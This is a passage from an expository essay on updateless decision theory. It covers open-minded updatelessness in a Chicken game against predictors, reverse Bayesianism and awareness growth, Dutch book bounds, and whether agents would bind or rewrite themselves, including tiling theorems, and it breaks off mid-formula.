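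In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth might leave the cactus alone, but it never occurs to her that the moth could become a pest itself. People can learn which kinds of decision tend to bring such surprises, so they can predict that their awareness will grow, though not what they will become aware of.

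Updating can't assign probability to a predictor the agent had never thought of. When a Bayesian agent observes E, its probability for a hypothesis H becomes P(H and E)/P(E). If the agent has thought only of Omega and No-mega, their probabilities add up to 1 both at the start and after any observation to which the agent gave some probability, so no probability is left for a third predictor. If the agent thought the observation impossible, P(E) is zero and the formula is undefined. The agent therefore has to construct a new prior over a larger set of possibilities.

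### Chicken with a crazy predictor

In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a predictor it had never thought of. They worry that commitment races could push early AI systems to commit to policies before thinking of the possibilities that matter.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that forecasts her whole policy perfectly. The predictor moves first and either swerves or "dares" (drives straight on). Alice sees its move and then chooses between the same two moves. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. She does best to dare when the predictor swerves, so the question is how she should respond when it dares.

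A normal predictor swerves if it forecasts that Alice will dare regardless, and dares if it forecasts that she will give way. Against it, she therefore gets 0 by daring regardless and −1 by giving way. A crazy predictor dares no matter what she would do. Macé and colleagues also count a predictor as crazy if it dares by mistake or because it misjudged her. They expect more realistic cases to involve opponents who have committed to a standard of fairness that the agent never considered.

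Let p be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare regardless | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better if p is above 1/10. If p is 0.05 and Alice has always known about both types, her best policy is to dare, which is worth −0.5 on average. If the predictor then dares, she can infer that it is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. Because she is updateless, she still dares, and they crash. An updateful Alice would swerve at that point, and a normal predictor that foresaw this would dare.

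### What Alice does after the discovery

Suppose that Alice has thought only of normal predictors. She plans to dare regardless and expects to get 0. Then the predictor dares, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that a predictor might be crazy. Macé and colleagues consider three ways she could remain updateless.

A closed-minded Alice carries on with her plan as if the idea had never occurred to her. She is dynamically consistent, but her plan may rest on a prior that leaves out something important. She may even be unable to follow it. For example, if a player discovers halfway through a board game that the rules forbid her planned move, the player would need a fallback, such as the closest plan that the rules allow.

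An open-minded Alice of the "ex-ante-optimal" kind (ex ante means "before the event") forms a new prior over everything she has now thought of, choosing the one she currently thinks she should have had at the start. She then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with what she has already done. The new prior does not reflect the fact that the predictor dared, so she is still updateless about that. She dares if she sets p at 0.05 and swerves if she sets it at 0.5.

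An "unexploitable" open-minded Alice does the same unless changing her policy would let an opponent exploit her. In that case she keeps to a policy she found acceptable before the discovery, which in this game means daring. The two open-minded versions agree when no opponent is involved. For example, a driver who has planned a route and then thinks of floods will replan under either version.

If Alice sets p at 0.5, the three versions compare as follows.

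| Version | Response when the predictor dares | Result against a normal predictor | Result against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Ex-ante-optimal | Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable | Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |

### How a predictor can exploit a new idea

A normal predictor forecasts Alice's whole policy, including how she would act if she came to think of crazy predictors. It can use this against the ex-ante-optimal Alice:

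1. Alice has thought only of normal predictors and plans to dare.
2. The normal predictor foresees that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors, set p above 1/10 and swerve.
3. It therefore dares. If it had expected her to drive on, it would have swerved.
4. Alice now thinks of crazy predictors. With p at 0.5, daring is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1.
5. She swerves and gets −1. A closed-minded Alice would have got 0, because the predictor would have swerved.

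Both types of predictor dare against someone who will give way, so this Alice gets no evidence from the daring that the predictor is crazy. The daring harms her only by making her aware that it might be. In general, an agent is exploitable in this sense if some opponent does best by making the agent aware of something that leads it to prefer policies that do worse against that opponent than the ones it preferred before.

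Alice can't always be both optimal and unexploitable, because she doesn't know which type of predictor has just dared. She has to drive on to give a normal predictor no reason to dare, but the best policy by her new prior is to swerve if p is above 1/10. If p is below 1/10, driving on achieves both aims.

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante-optimal version and think the unexploitable one puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. If Alice accepts her new prior and wants the best policy by that prior, she has to accept that a normal predictor will sometimes take advantage of her. Swerving loses her 1 against a normal predictor and saves her 9 against a crazy one, so it is worthwhile when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which again means p above 1/10. The argument is sound as long as she has a good way of choosing p.

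### Whether a revocable commitment loses its value

The LessWrong commenter Dagon objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in the ordinary game of Chicken. If a driver is almost certain that she is committing first against a rational opponent, she should commit. Being able to back out hurts her if the opponent commits in the meantime. If she suspects her picture of the game is incomplete, she should allow for that in her current probabilities, because she can't use information she doesn't have yet.

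Macé and colleagues replied that whether Alice gives up expected value depends on the prior one uses. By her original prior, which leaves out crazy predictors, Dagon is right: driving on is worth 0 and giving way is worth −1. By the new prior, with p at 0.5, driving on is worth −5. Dagon's advice to choose by one's present probabilities covers what Alice should do when she makes the commitment, but it is no reason to keep using the old probabilities once she thinks they left out something important.

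Kokotajlo, whose work on commitment races had prompted the question, raised a more serious objection under the same post. The commitment race would continue, because agents could race to put ideas into one another's heads. When one agent makes a threat that the other had never imagined, the victim revises its prior to include agents that make such threats, and under the revised prior it should give in.

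The reply was that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors from the start. If she had known, with the same prior, she would have planned to swerve, and a normal predictor would have dared. So opponents have an incentive to tell her only about things she would have wanted to take into account anyway. On this view, an agent that has committed early can safely keep thinking, because it can revise a policy that was based on a poor understanding of its opponents.

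That reply works if Alice becomes aware of all the relevant possibilities, but an opponent can choose which ones to reveal. Imagine a third type of predictor, a bluffer, which always dares at first but turns aside if Alice drives on. Suppose a sensible prior would be 40 per cent normal predictors, 52 per cent bluffers and 8 per cent crazy ones. Daring is then worth −0.8 and swerving −1, so a fully informed Alice dares. Now suppose that a normal predictor's move makes her think of crazy predictors but not of bluffers. If she keeps the relative probabilities of the two types she knows about, she gives crazy predictors a probability of 1/6. Daring now seems to be worth about −1.67, so she swerves. Becoming more aware has led her to make a worse choice, which benefits the predictor.

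An open-minded agent might decide to close its mind, but Macé and colleagues think it would want to do so only if staying open-minded takes more computation, could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or changes how others treat it. For example, other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

### A hypothesis for everything else

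Dagon's advice to allow for an incomplete picture suggests a simpler solution. Alice could include a catch-all hypothesis in her prior from the start, such as "the predictor is of some type I haven't thought of". Suppose she gives it probability c and expects such a predictor to dare whatever she does. Daring regardless is then worth −10c, so she will plan to give way if c is above 1/10.

Macé and colleagues agreed that Alice should include a catch-all and that it could prevent some bad commitments. But she still has to decide what to do when a specific new possibility occurs to her. Suppose she gave the catch-all a probability c of 0.05, so she planned to dare. Then the predictor dares, and she thinks of crazy predictors for the first time. If she counts them as part of the old catch-all, their probability can be at most 0.05, and she dares as planned. But she picked 0.05 without knowing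 what it covered. If she now thinks crazy predictors deserved a prior probability of 0.5, she has to choose between her earlier judgement and her present one, just as she would without a catch-all.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, point out that "something else" means everything outside the listed possibilities, so to understand it an agent would seem to need a grasp of the complete set, including the possibilities it can't describe. They accept that people can have opinions about quite vague propositions but doubt that rationality requires everyone to have a catch-all. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the usual case against catch-alls fails and that orthodox Bayesianism can describe awareness growth well. On her account, growing awareness lets a person make finer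 distinctions among possibilities.

An agent that expects surprises may also face stricter requirements than one that doesn't. Stefánsson, drawing on joint work with Steele, argues that rationality strictly limits how people can expect to respond to growth in awareness that they anticipate, but hardly limits how they may change their beliefs when their awareness actually grows.

### Choosing the new prior

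Whether Alice dares or swerves depends on the value she gives p, and Macé and colleagues leave open how she should choose it. One option is the principle of indifference, which gives each hypothesis the same probability and so makes p equal to 0.5. They use it as an example but call it unrealistic. Alice would do better to consider where predictors come from, for instance whether evolution could have produced some that like to crash. They would also like agents to be able to revise their priors on discovering better principles for setting them. (Demski goes further in the same direction, and would let an agent revise its prior over possibilities it had already considered.)

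Kokotajlo was suspicious of reconstructing a prior, because it requires the agent to separate what it knows from evidence from what it knows by reasoning. Suppose an agent first thinks of a mathematical claim while reading its proof. To be open-minded and updateless, it has to work out what probability it should have assigned the claim without the proof, and there is no accepted way to do that. The reply to Kokotajlo was that every decision theory with priors over mathematical claims has this problem. That is true, but an open-minded agent runs into it each time it thinks of a new claim.

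The best-known formal rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed. It tells an agent to keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent had already considered, P is its old probability function and P⁺ its new one, then

P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B).

Suppose Alice had given normal predictors a probability of 0.8 and timid ones, which always swerve, 0.2. If she now gives crazy predictors a probability of 0.1, the other two fall to 0.72 and 0.18, which keeps their ratio at four to one.

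However, the rule doesn't tell her to choose 0.1. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) notes that the rule leaves the new probabilities partly undetermined, and proposes an extra assumption to narrow them down. In the original game, Alice had thought only of normal predictors, so she has no ratio to keep. Reverse Bayesianism then allows any value of p, so it permits both daring and swerving.

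The rule can also give wrong answers about the old possibilities, because a new idea may change their relative probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He thinks they are either having an affair or just warm friends, with probabilities of, say, 0.9 and 0.1. Then another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He had never considered this, and it makes an affair much less probable compared with friendship, but under reverse Bayesianism he would have to keep the ratio at nine to one.

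The same thing can happen when a person only divides old possibilities more finely. In another of their examples, a cinema-goer wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the language could be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

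Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no formal restriction will fix the rule. In the first of her two cases, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who lives there too, and you hear singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. It seems natural to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and lower both, for example to 1/3 each, which raises the probability that a tenant is singing to 2/3.

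In the other case, somebody is about to toss a fair coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you assign heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. You then realise that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and tails should clearly stay at 0.5, and only the probability of "lion" should fall.

The old probabilities have the same structure in both cases, yet the right responses differ. If you kept all the old ratios, the other tenant and Stonehenge would both get probability zero. Mahtani explains the difference by saying that people have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't consciously considering. You would be mildly surprised to find another tenant in a flat you hardly know, and astonished to find one in the home of close friends you often visit. She thinks these attitudes help determine the new probabilities. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness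 revision and belief extension*, responds to her cases by separating two stages, in which the agent first revises its picture of what is possible and then extends its beliefs to that picture.

Alice's problem can take either form. Suppose she gave a probability of 0.5 each to a human driver who always swerves and a machine that is a normal predictor, and then realises that a machine could also be crazy. If she gave those probabilities because she knew that half of all drivers are machines, the probability of a crazy machine has to come out of the machines' half, as with the coin. If she had divided her belief equally among the kinds of driver she could think of, she might now give each of the three kinds 1/3, as with the tenants. She can't work out which to do from her old probabilities alone, because they are the same in both cases.

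### Whether rare revisions are safe

An agent with no rule for choosing new priors might still hope to do itself little harm if it rarely needs one. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) proves a result of this kind. It considers a person who is certain that a coin is fair and then sees 100 heads in a row. By Bayes' rule, she must still give the next toss even odds. A broader prior that includes biased coins would solve this, but it would fail if the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails. Nobody can list every such pattern in advance, so she may prefer to drop her model when something surprising happens.

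This exposes her to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose her model gives a certain pattern a 5 per cent chance of appearing and gives heads a 50 per cent chance on the toss after it. If the pattern appears, she will abandon the model and give heads a 90 per cent chance. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her three bets, each of which she considers fair at the time.

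| Bet | Pattern, then heads | Pattern, then tails | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, on the toss after the pattern | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| At the start, on whether the pattern appears | +$76 | +$76 | −$4 |
| After the pattern, on the next toss | +$20 | −$180 | Not offered |
| Total | −$4 | −$4 | −$4 |

Weinstein shows that the sure loss from such a scheme can't exceed the probability of changing models multiplied by the most the person could lose on bets she makes after the change. Here that limit is 5 per cent of $180, or $9. By her original probabilities, the bets she accepts before the change don't lose money on average, and the later ones matter only in the 5 per cent of cases where she changes models. Her average loss is therefore at most $9, and a sure loss can't be larger than the average loss. The 5 per cent has to cover every surprise that would make her change models,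 since someone who finds a surprising pattern in every sequence is certain to change models.

This protection doesn't carry over to predictors, because the limit depends on the probability that the old model gives to the surprise. If the bookmaker could make the pattern appear, he would leave out the bet on whether it appears and take $80 from her every time. That still wouldn't be a Dutch book, since she would have lost nothing without the pattern. A normal predictor has this control over Alice because it can dare whenever it expects her to give way. Her old model gave zero probability to the predictor daring, so Weinstein's limit on her sure loss is also zero. The limit holds, since she loses nothing if the predictor swerves, but she still loses 1 when it dares.

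Weinstein also describes how a person can keep changes of model rare without foreseeing all of them. When she begins to suspect a new pattern, she decides which later observations would convince her, while they are still improbable. Alice has no time for this, because the move that gives her the idea of a crazy predictor is the one she has to respond to. An agent can also limit its losses by risking little just after it abandons a model, even if an opponent caused the change. Alice can't do this in Chicken either, because once the predictor has dared, she must either accept a loss of 1 or risk a loss of 10.

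## Whether an agent that updates would bind itself to stop

An agent that updates late, updates in part or revises its prior after a surprise can often foresee that it will do so. Before the evidence arrives, it can ask whether it wants its later self to update at all. In defending his own proposals, Demski imagines a critic who answers that it doesn't, so that every compromise between updating and not updating is unstable. The critic's argument has four premises:

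1. Judged by the agent's prior, no way of updating does better than the best policy.
2. The agent can bind itself to that policy.
3. The agent trusts its prior.
4. Binding itself now affects predictors in the same way as choosing the same actions later.

If all four are true, an agent that updates would use its first opportunity to stop.

When one toss governed every meeting, the agent that lags half a lifetime behind its evidence paid for ten weeks and then stopped. Before it learned the result, that plan was worth $49,500 on average. If there were 100 weekly meetings and it bound itself to pay at every one, it would expect $495,000. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $445,500 to keep itself from ever updating on the toss.

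### What the agent would bind itself to

The first premise is nearly true by definition. A way of updating leads to some action after every observation, so it amounts to a policy. By any given prior, the best policy is at least as good as every other. The premise fails only in unusual cases, for example if a predictor pays agents for using Bayes' rule, whatever they then do. It also covers only observations the agent has thought of, because a policy assigns no action to the others.

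An agent that binds itself to the best policy may still respond to evidence, depending, as with the auxiliary bit, on what Omega holds fixed. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe a mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally probable, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. Let h be the probability of heads given those tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it really saw, paying is worth

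100(1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h

dollars, so the agent should pay when h is below 10/11. After nine heads in ten practice tosses, h is 10/12 and the agent pays. After 20 heads in 20, h is 21/22 and it refuses.

Suppose instead that Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. Paying after a given sequence then raises the chance of a prize after every sequence. The value of paying, per unit of the given sequence's probability, is 50 − 10h. This is always positive, so the agent pays even after 20 heads.

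The second premise requires the agent to predict its own later choice, as well as to have the physical means of binding itself. Suppose an agent is about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Before it sees the boxes, it can deposit $1,001, which it gets back only if it takes one box. The deposit makes leaving the $1,000 behind the better choice by $1, so Omega fills the large box and the agent ends up with $1,000,000. But an agent that assumes it will carry out whatever plan it likes best sees no use for the deposit, because taking one box would pay $1,000,000 either way. Only an agent that predicts its own later choice, which decision theorists call "sophisticated", sees that without the deposit it would take both boxes and find the large one empty. A "resolute" agent needs no deposit, since it carries out the plan it has adopted.

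Even an agent that knows itself well might not bind itself to UDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers what a causal decision theorist would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own decision procedure at time t. The agent would make itself optimise from then on according to the causal relations it recognised at t. The rewritten agent would take one box if the predictor examines it after t. It would take both if the predictor examined it before t, because rewriting itself can no longer cause a different forecast. Two copies of a causal agent might also leave themselves unchanged when both would gain from changing, because each treats the other as independent even though if one rewrites itself, so will the other.

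An agent that binds itself at time t keeps what it knew at t. It has a reason to bind itself to pay Omega before the toss, but not once it has updated on tails. The argument therefore gives an agent a reason to stop updating on future evidence, but not to return to its original prior.

### Whether the agent should trust its prior

Demski's main reply is to the third premise. His critic holds that an agent must trust its prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give. To support this, the critic cites Ben Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. An agent that rates beliefs by how useful they would be for the decisions it expects to make tends to rate its own highest.

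Demski answers that this holds only for rival beliefs the agent can write out in full. Suppose Alice gives a claim a probability of 0.5. She knows that Bob has looked into it and now gives it either 0.9 or 0.1, and she thinks his probabilities are reliable. If beliefs are scored by squared error, where lower is better, Alice expects her 0.5 to score 0.25. She expects any other number she could pick without hearing from Bob to score worse, such as 0.41 for a probability of 0.9. Yet she expects Bob's probability, whichever it is, to score 0.09. An agent can think of its own later beliefs the way Alice thinks of Bob's.

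The critic can answer that if Alice trusts Bob, her prior already includes a plan for using his number when she hears it, so she doesn't need a new prior. Counterfactual mugging supports this answer. Before the toss, the agent knows that its later self will have more accurate beliefs about the coin, and it still wants that later self to pay. Demski's reply works only if the agent expects its later beliefs to be better for weighing possibilities such as Lizard World against one another, which is what the prior is for.

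Demski thinks an agent with a broad prior should expect this. Such a prior contains a lot of nonsense, and if people can see that being updateless about it causes trouble, a rational agent can too. He suspects that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance.

He also points out that an agent can't always use its prior to plan for its later beliefs, because the prior would have to contain a model of every form those beliefs might take. An agent that expects answers to just 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million combinations to consider, and its later beliefs may be larger and more detailed than its present ones. Updating may then take less computation than planning. The critic can accept this and still regard UDT as the ideal that limited agents approximate.

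Demski resists that conclusion because decision theorists make an assumption about the agent's prior when they call Omega's coin fair. If probabilities only describe someone's ignorance, no coin is really fair, since each toss lands one way or the other. Stipulating a fair coin therefore assumes that the agent's prior is good, while a real agent is still working out which prior would be good. He grants that if an agent trusts its prior, being updateless is best wherever updating is best, and in some other cases too. That is enough to support the critic's argument when the agent knows the coin's odds and the predictor's rule. For a new agent with an absurd prior, the third premise is the weakest of the four.

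### Whether binding now is the same as choosing later

A commenter on Demski's defence of open-minded updatelessness disputed the fourth premise, drawing on *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*. That paper argues that an evidential agent would not turn itself into an updateless evidential agent. The commenter thought the argument also showed that an updateless evidential agent would change itself, because its later decision may provide evidence about things that its earlier decision does not.

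Suppose that helping a distant agent costs $100 and that the distant agent's help is worth $1,000. The later self will be a vast computer much like the distant agent, while the early self is a small program unlike either. The prior gives a 0.9 probability that the distant agent helps if the later self freely chooses to help, and 0.1 if it freely refuses. Helping is then worth $800 to the later self and refusing $100, so it will help if left free. The early self can instead bind it to refuse. The early self's choice is no evidence about the distant agent, so the chance of receiving help stays at 0.9. Binding is worth $900, compared with $800 for leaving the later self free.

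Both selves use the same prior and neither has updated, but the earlier one still wants to overrule the later one. The commenter's example was a person who programs an AI that faces the same choice a thousand years later with a computer the size of Jupiter. The person's decision would be evidence mostly about other humans and evolved species, and the AI's mostly about other superintelligences.

Demski replied that every proof of self-endorsement needs assumptions. Excluding this case requires assuming that an action and an earlier act that enforces it have the same correlations. He called that a big assumption but one he would expect to need, since it expresses the idea that the environment responds to an agent's policy and not to how the agent computes it. The commenter agreed that the assumption would be enough, but would not rely on it in practice. Demski saw theorems under such assumptions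 as sanity checks. He thought a theory should behave well in the easy cases and at least reasonably in others. He also thought it quite plausible that UDT itself needs generalising.

This objection undermines the idea that binding leads to UDT and stops there, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to keep updating, because the early self in the example still binds the later one.

### Theorems about self-endorsement

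A decision theory endorses itself if an agent that follows it never prefers to rewrite itself to follow another. Researchers call this property "tiling" because it repeats over time, like tiles across a floor. *Seeking Collaborators* describes the tiling problem as working out when a predecessor will deliberately modify its successor. In 2024 Demski knew of no tiling theorem for UDT and said its self-endorsement was only a conjecture. The following year, he and his colleagues published sketches of several such theorems.

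They treat Dai's two versions of the theory separately. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, while UDT 1.0 uses the prior to choose each action individually.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that rewrites itself | Payoffs depend only on how the agent outwardly behaves | One calculation settles everything, so no later self makes a decision that the agent has to trust |
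| UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers an action that rewrites itself | The same, and good policies consist of actions that each look good | The agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it coordinates well |
| The same result for UDT 1.0, with more realistic reasoning | Each rewriting changes one later action, and the agent knows how well its later self will choose | The agent must know the value of a choice before it knows what the choice is |

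The first proof relies on the fact that for every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If payoffs depend only on that behaviour, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself.

UDT 1.0 needs the assumption about coordination because, as Dai found, it can fail to coordinate with itself. An agent that fails in this way would gain by rewriting itself to use UDT 1.1.

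In the third theorem, the agent reasons about a later self whose choice it can't foresee. Fixing one later action is worth as much as behaving the same way now and having the later self take that action anyway, so it can't be worth more than the best combination of a present and a later action. If the agent is sure that its later self will choose its part of that combination, and that the choice will be as valuable as expected, it has no reason to interfere. Demski and colleagues compare this confidence to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They consider the assumption rather strong and the limits on rewriting severe.

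The first step of the proof also excludes the example of the distant agent, where a forced refusal by the later self was worth more than a free one because only a free refusal counted as evidence. The theorem therefore assumes a precise form of the fourth premise, so it can't be used to defend that premise.

Learning makes self-endorsement harder to prove. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes that its argument fails if the agent explores, because an agent that sometimes tries actions at random no longer always takes the one it rates highest. It then has a reason to remove exploration from its later self. But without exploration it may never find out what the other actions are worth. Demski and colleagues add that no agent can learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

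The unsigned notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claim to extend the third theorem to agents that learn. If the later self's choice may fall short of the best by up to ε, the agent can expect to gain at most ε by interfering. According to the notes, a suitable learner's average gain from interfering falls to zero over time. The ε bound follows easily from the original proof, but the longer arguments need independent checking. Even if they are right, the agent could still prefer to rewrite itself on rare occasions, and a single permanent change could end its learning.

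Progress since then has been modest. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski calls his follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, an incremental improvement. He has also given the question lower priority. In his MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, he writes that he now works on modelling trust between agents that update.

All the theorems for UDT use a fixed prior to evaluate rewriting. They concern an agent that is already updateless, and they can hold just as well for one whose prior gives the lizards too much weight. They don't establish that an updating agent should trust its prior enough to stop updating.

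### Soto's trade-off and Yudkowsky's reply

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness about mathematics, argues that no procedure keeps all the benefits of both learning and not updating. Information helps an agent choose well, but if its choices depend on information, others can influence them. In Chicken, a driver who swerves whenever the other has committed to driving straight avoids every crash, but this gives the other driver a reason to commit.

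Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and decides afterwards which information to use, that decision will depend on what it has learned. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π as its coin and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that learns that the digit is odd and then considers whether to use that fact will notice that using it saves $100. If the agent's rule for choosing what to use doesn't depend on the digit, it is being updateless about the digit.

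The trade-off disappears if the agent can foresee every use of the information. Soto imagines that the digit will be useful only if a television host asks about it. Say the host pays $1,000 for the right answer. The agent can adopt the policy of computing the digit for the host and paying Omega regardless of what the digit is. This earns $1,000 from the host and $4,950 on average from Omega, so the agent gives up nothing. The difficulty comes from uses the agent can't foresee or has misjudged.

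Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent fears information. On his view, learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted in that situation. An agent that learns this way stays coordinated with its other possible selves, so it has no need to remain ignorant. It would need to only if another agent punished it for knowing something, even though doing so left that other agent worse off.

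Soto agreed that updateless agents learn in this sense, and said he had caricatured them for a general audience. His trade-off concerns how much an agent's actions should depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide this using its prior, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that conflict. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would come to share beliefs or standards of fairness that prevent such conflicts.

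Another participant found it strange that a procedure with no internal conflict could lead to predictably bad results. Soto answered that the agent couldn't predict those results from its own prior. Yudkowsky's reply is limited in the same way, because responding as one's past self would have wanted is good advice only to the extent that the past self knew what to want.

Soto suspects that updateless agents may do worse on average in complex environments, and compares them to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. If a gambler has a 60 per cent chance of doubling each stake and otherwise loses it, staking everything ten times in a row multiplies their wealth by about 6.2 on average, but leaves them with nothing in more than 99 cases out of 100. If they stake a fifth of their wealth each time, they grow richer more slowly on average but never go broke. He grants that agents that update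 might instead lose most of their resources to others who exploit them, and doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

### Splitting the difference over many rounds

Demski thinks an agent that faces Omega repeatedly can have some of both benefits. If one coin toss governs every meeting, the agent could pay a limited number of times, or some fraction of the times, and then stop. It would gain something from being updateless without losing too much if the coin fell tails.

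Soto replied that you can't have your cake and eat it too. Someone with five cakes can eat some and keep the others, but can't both eat and keep the same cake. Demski saw no disagreement, since he had only claimed that one can eat some cakes and keep others. He added that one can even divide a single cake by choosing at random.

The arithmetic supports both of them. With ten meetings and one toss, an agent gains $10,000 on heads or loses $100 on tails for each time it pays. Paying three times gains $30,000 on heads or loses $300 on tails. Paying with probability one half at a single meeting gains an average of $5,000 on heads or loses an average of $50 on tails. These results are intermediate, and no number of payments gives the full $100,000 on heads at no cost on tails.

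Splitting also doesn't answer the critic's argument. Under the prior, each further payment is worth $4,950 on average, so an agent that plans to stop after three would expect to gain $34,650 by binding itself to pay at the other seven meetings. It can decline only if it aims for something other than the highest expected gain under that prior, such as the bargain between possible worlds that Demski considered.

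The two also disagree about what to study next. Soto doubts that an agent can tell safe updates from unsafe ones in advance, because a predictor could punish even updating on which prior one endorses. He would therefore study the particular priors and environments that real agents have. Demski accepts that general theories need simplifying assumptions, but expects much of what we learn from them to survive under more realistic ones, the way much of Newton's theory of gravity survived Einstein's.

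### When consistency prevents learning

Cole Wyeth argued in 2025 that an extreme demand for consistency conflicts with learning. Consistency is ordinarily a good standard for beliefs. It protects an agent from Dutch books, and Bayesian updating preserves it over time. Consistent beliefs can still be false, but Wyeth is usually content with this because he expects reasonable priors to converge as evidence accumulates. An updateless agent lacks this reassurance because it keeps judging its policies by its original probabilities.

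Wyeth asks how far back the hypothetical commitments should go. If others might have examined the agent's code when deciding whether to create it, updatelessness implies that the commitments should go back to before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. According to Wyeth, updateless theorists don't agree on an answer. He thinks extending the idea to mathematics makes the problem worse, because one early mistake could then make an agent follow a foolish strategy forever.

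A later starting point, such as when the agent first knows the basic facts about its universe, would avoid much of this. Wyeth asks why the agent shouldn't just make its commitments at that point, and answers that it can't think through every possible commitment at once. On this account, updatelessness is partly a way for limited agents to make up for commitments they had no time to consider.

He himself suggests that an agent should use evidential decision theory to choose its commitments, relying on everything it knows at the time. An agent can gain a lot by waiting to commit. If the Lizard World agent had bound itself only after its first ten observations on Earth, the lizards would have had to offer about a thousand times as much to make it refuse Omega.

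An agent that can rewrite itself without restriction might, however, do so before it has learned anything. Wyeth admits this, but thinks that situation would be dangerous for an agent with any decision theory. He hopes that an agent that needs to do a lot of mathematics before it sees the point of rewriting itself will have learned enough by then. He also allows that UDT could solve the problem with a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is well informed, but nobody has yet constructed such a prior.

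He accepts most of the critic's argument, since under his proposal the agent still binds itself. He disagrees about when it should do so, and the critic's advice to act at the first opportunity is the hardest part of the argument to defend.

### Binding and deciding

Philosophers have debated binding without tying it to UDT. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne conclude from puzzles about infinity that ideally rational agents need the ability to bind themselves. For example, suppose someone cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to you one at a time. Every slice is worth having, but you will be terribly punished if you take infinitely many. Whatever you do about the others, taking one more slice never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so at each offer you do better to accept. But if you always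 accept, you will be punished. You could avoid this by binding yourself to stop after a million slices.

Christopher Meacham, in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), compares this conclusion to the claim that ideally rational agents need the ability to choose at random. He thinks that claim is clearly false. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, has some sympathy for both claims. He notes that binding would help in many other situations, including games where rational players do badly because they can't make credible threats or promises.

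Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that you should bind yourself to take one box if you get the chance before the prediction. But he denies that you would later be *deciding* to take one box, because binding makes your future self an automaton that executes a plan whatever its information and goals at the time. He thinks nobody can rationally decide to take one box, although a rational agent may end up doing so. He can therefore accept most of the case for binding without changing his theory of choice.

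Resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), lies between binding and updatelessness. A resolute agent remains free to abandon its plan, but keeps to it because it actually adopted that plan earlier. McClennen argued that sticking to plans would save some kinds of agents from a sure loss over a series of decisions.

Wolfgang Spohn goes further and thinks people should bind themselves to take one box even if they don't know whether they will ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it finds that you would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this new case, so those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would take both get $1,001,000.

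Let p be the probability that you will face Newcomb's problem and r the probability that you will face the Revenge. Binding yourself to take one box in Newcomb's problem gains

999,000p − 1,000,000r

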